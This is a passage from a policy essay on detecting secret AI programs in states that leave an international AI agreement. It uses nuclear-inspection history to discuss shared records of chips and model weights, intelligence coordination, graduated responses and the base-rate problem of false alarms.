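Members could keep a shared record of staff, chips and models from the day each state joins. In 1994, it took less than a month for inspectors in North Korea to lose their chance to reconstruct the reactor's history, and a departing government might be as uncooperative as North Korea was. The record should include who had access to which weights, since nobody can count secret copies afterwards. It would be safest to assume that the state has every model its people could have copied. But the record would help foreign spies choose whom to recruit, and researchers may refuse to join a lab that keeps one. It would also go out of date, as Soviet knowledge of China's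 program had by 1964. The list of chips is probably worth keeping even if members cannot agree on the list of people.

Each government should also make one office responsible for following the former member. Before India's test, American agencies each assumed that someone else was looking for hard evidence. But a single office can become attached to one theory. In China's case, the minority of experts who doubted the official view of Lanzhou turned out to be right. The office should therefore be able to order someone to examine a photograph or follow up a report, but not to suppress other agencies' dissent. Sharing intelligence between governments would be harder. In 1972 the United States would not give Canada details of its reports on India, although Canada was best placed to check them.

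Before the state leaves, analysts could write down the odds that it will run a secret program and the signs they would expect to see, then revise both every few months. In 1963, as their reasons for believing that Lanzhou was not operating weakened, analysts found new ones. That would have been harder if they had said beforehand what would change their minds. But if the list leaks, the other government will know what to hide, much as India did after an American ambassador showed its officials a photograph in 1995. The list may also draw analysts' attention to the expected route, as happened with plutonium at Baotou. They can reduce that risk by including at least one route they consider unlikely and estimating how quickly it would work.

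A warning is of little use unless governments have already decided how to respond. A state that starts from an inherited model may finish a new one within months or even days of the first sign, and Forethought would require a two-thirds vote for any enforcement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and allows direct disruption of a project if those fail. They also point out that detecting secret violations does not stop a state that breaks the rules openly.

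Automatic penalties would be dangerous because the evidence may be wrong, as it was in Iraq, and because the threat of penalties could lead a state to hide work it would otherwise have done in public. It makes more sense to respond to weak evidence with small steps that governments can reverse, such as asking a private question, requesting a visit or tightening security around the lab's own model weights. Sanctions should require much stronger evidence.

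Governments should expect most alarms to be false if secret programs are rare. If one former member state in 20 ran a secret program in a given year, and monitors detected nine out of ten such programs but wrongly suspected one in ten of the other states, 200 cases would produce 9 correct alarms and 19 false ones. An alarm would still be worth investigating, because the estimated chance of a secret program would rise from 5 percent to about 32 percent.

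However, officials who hear that two in three alarms are false may start to ignore them, and a former member could exploit this by deliberately causing a few false alarms. It might even benefit from them directly, as North Korea may have done when it received food aid after opening the empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri.
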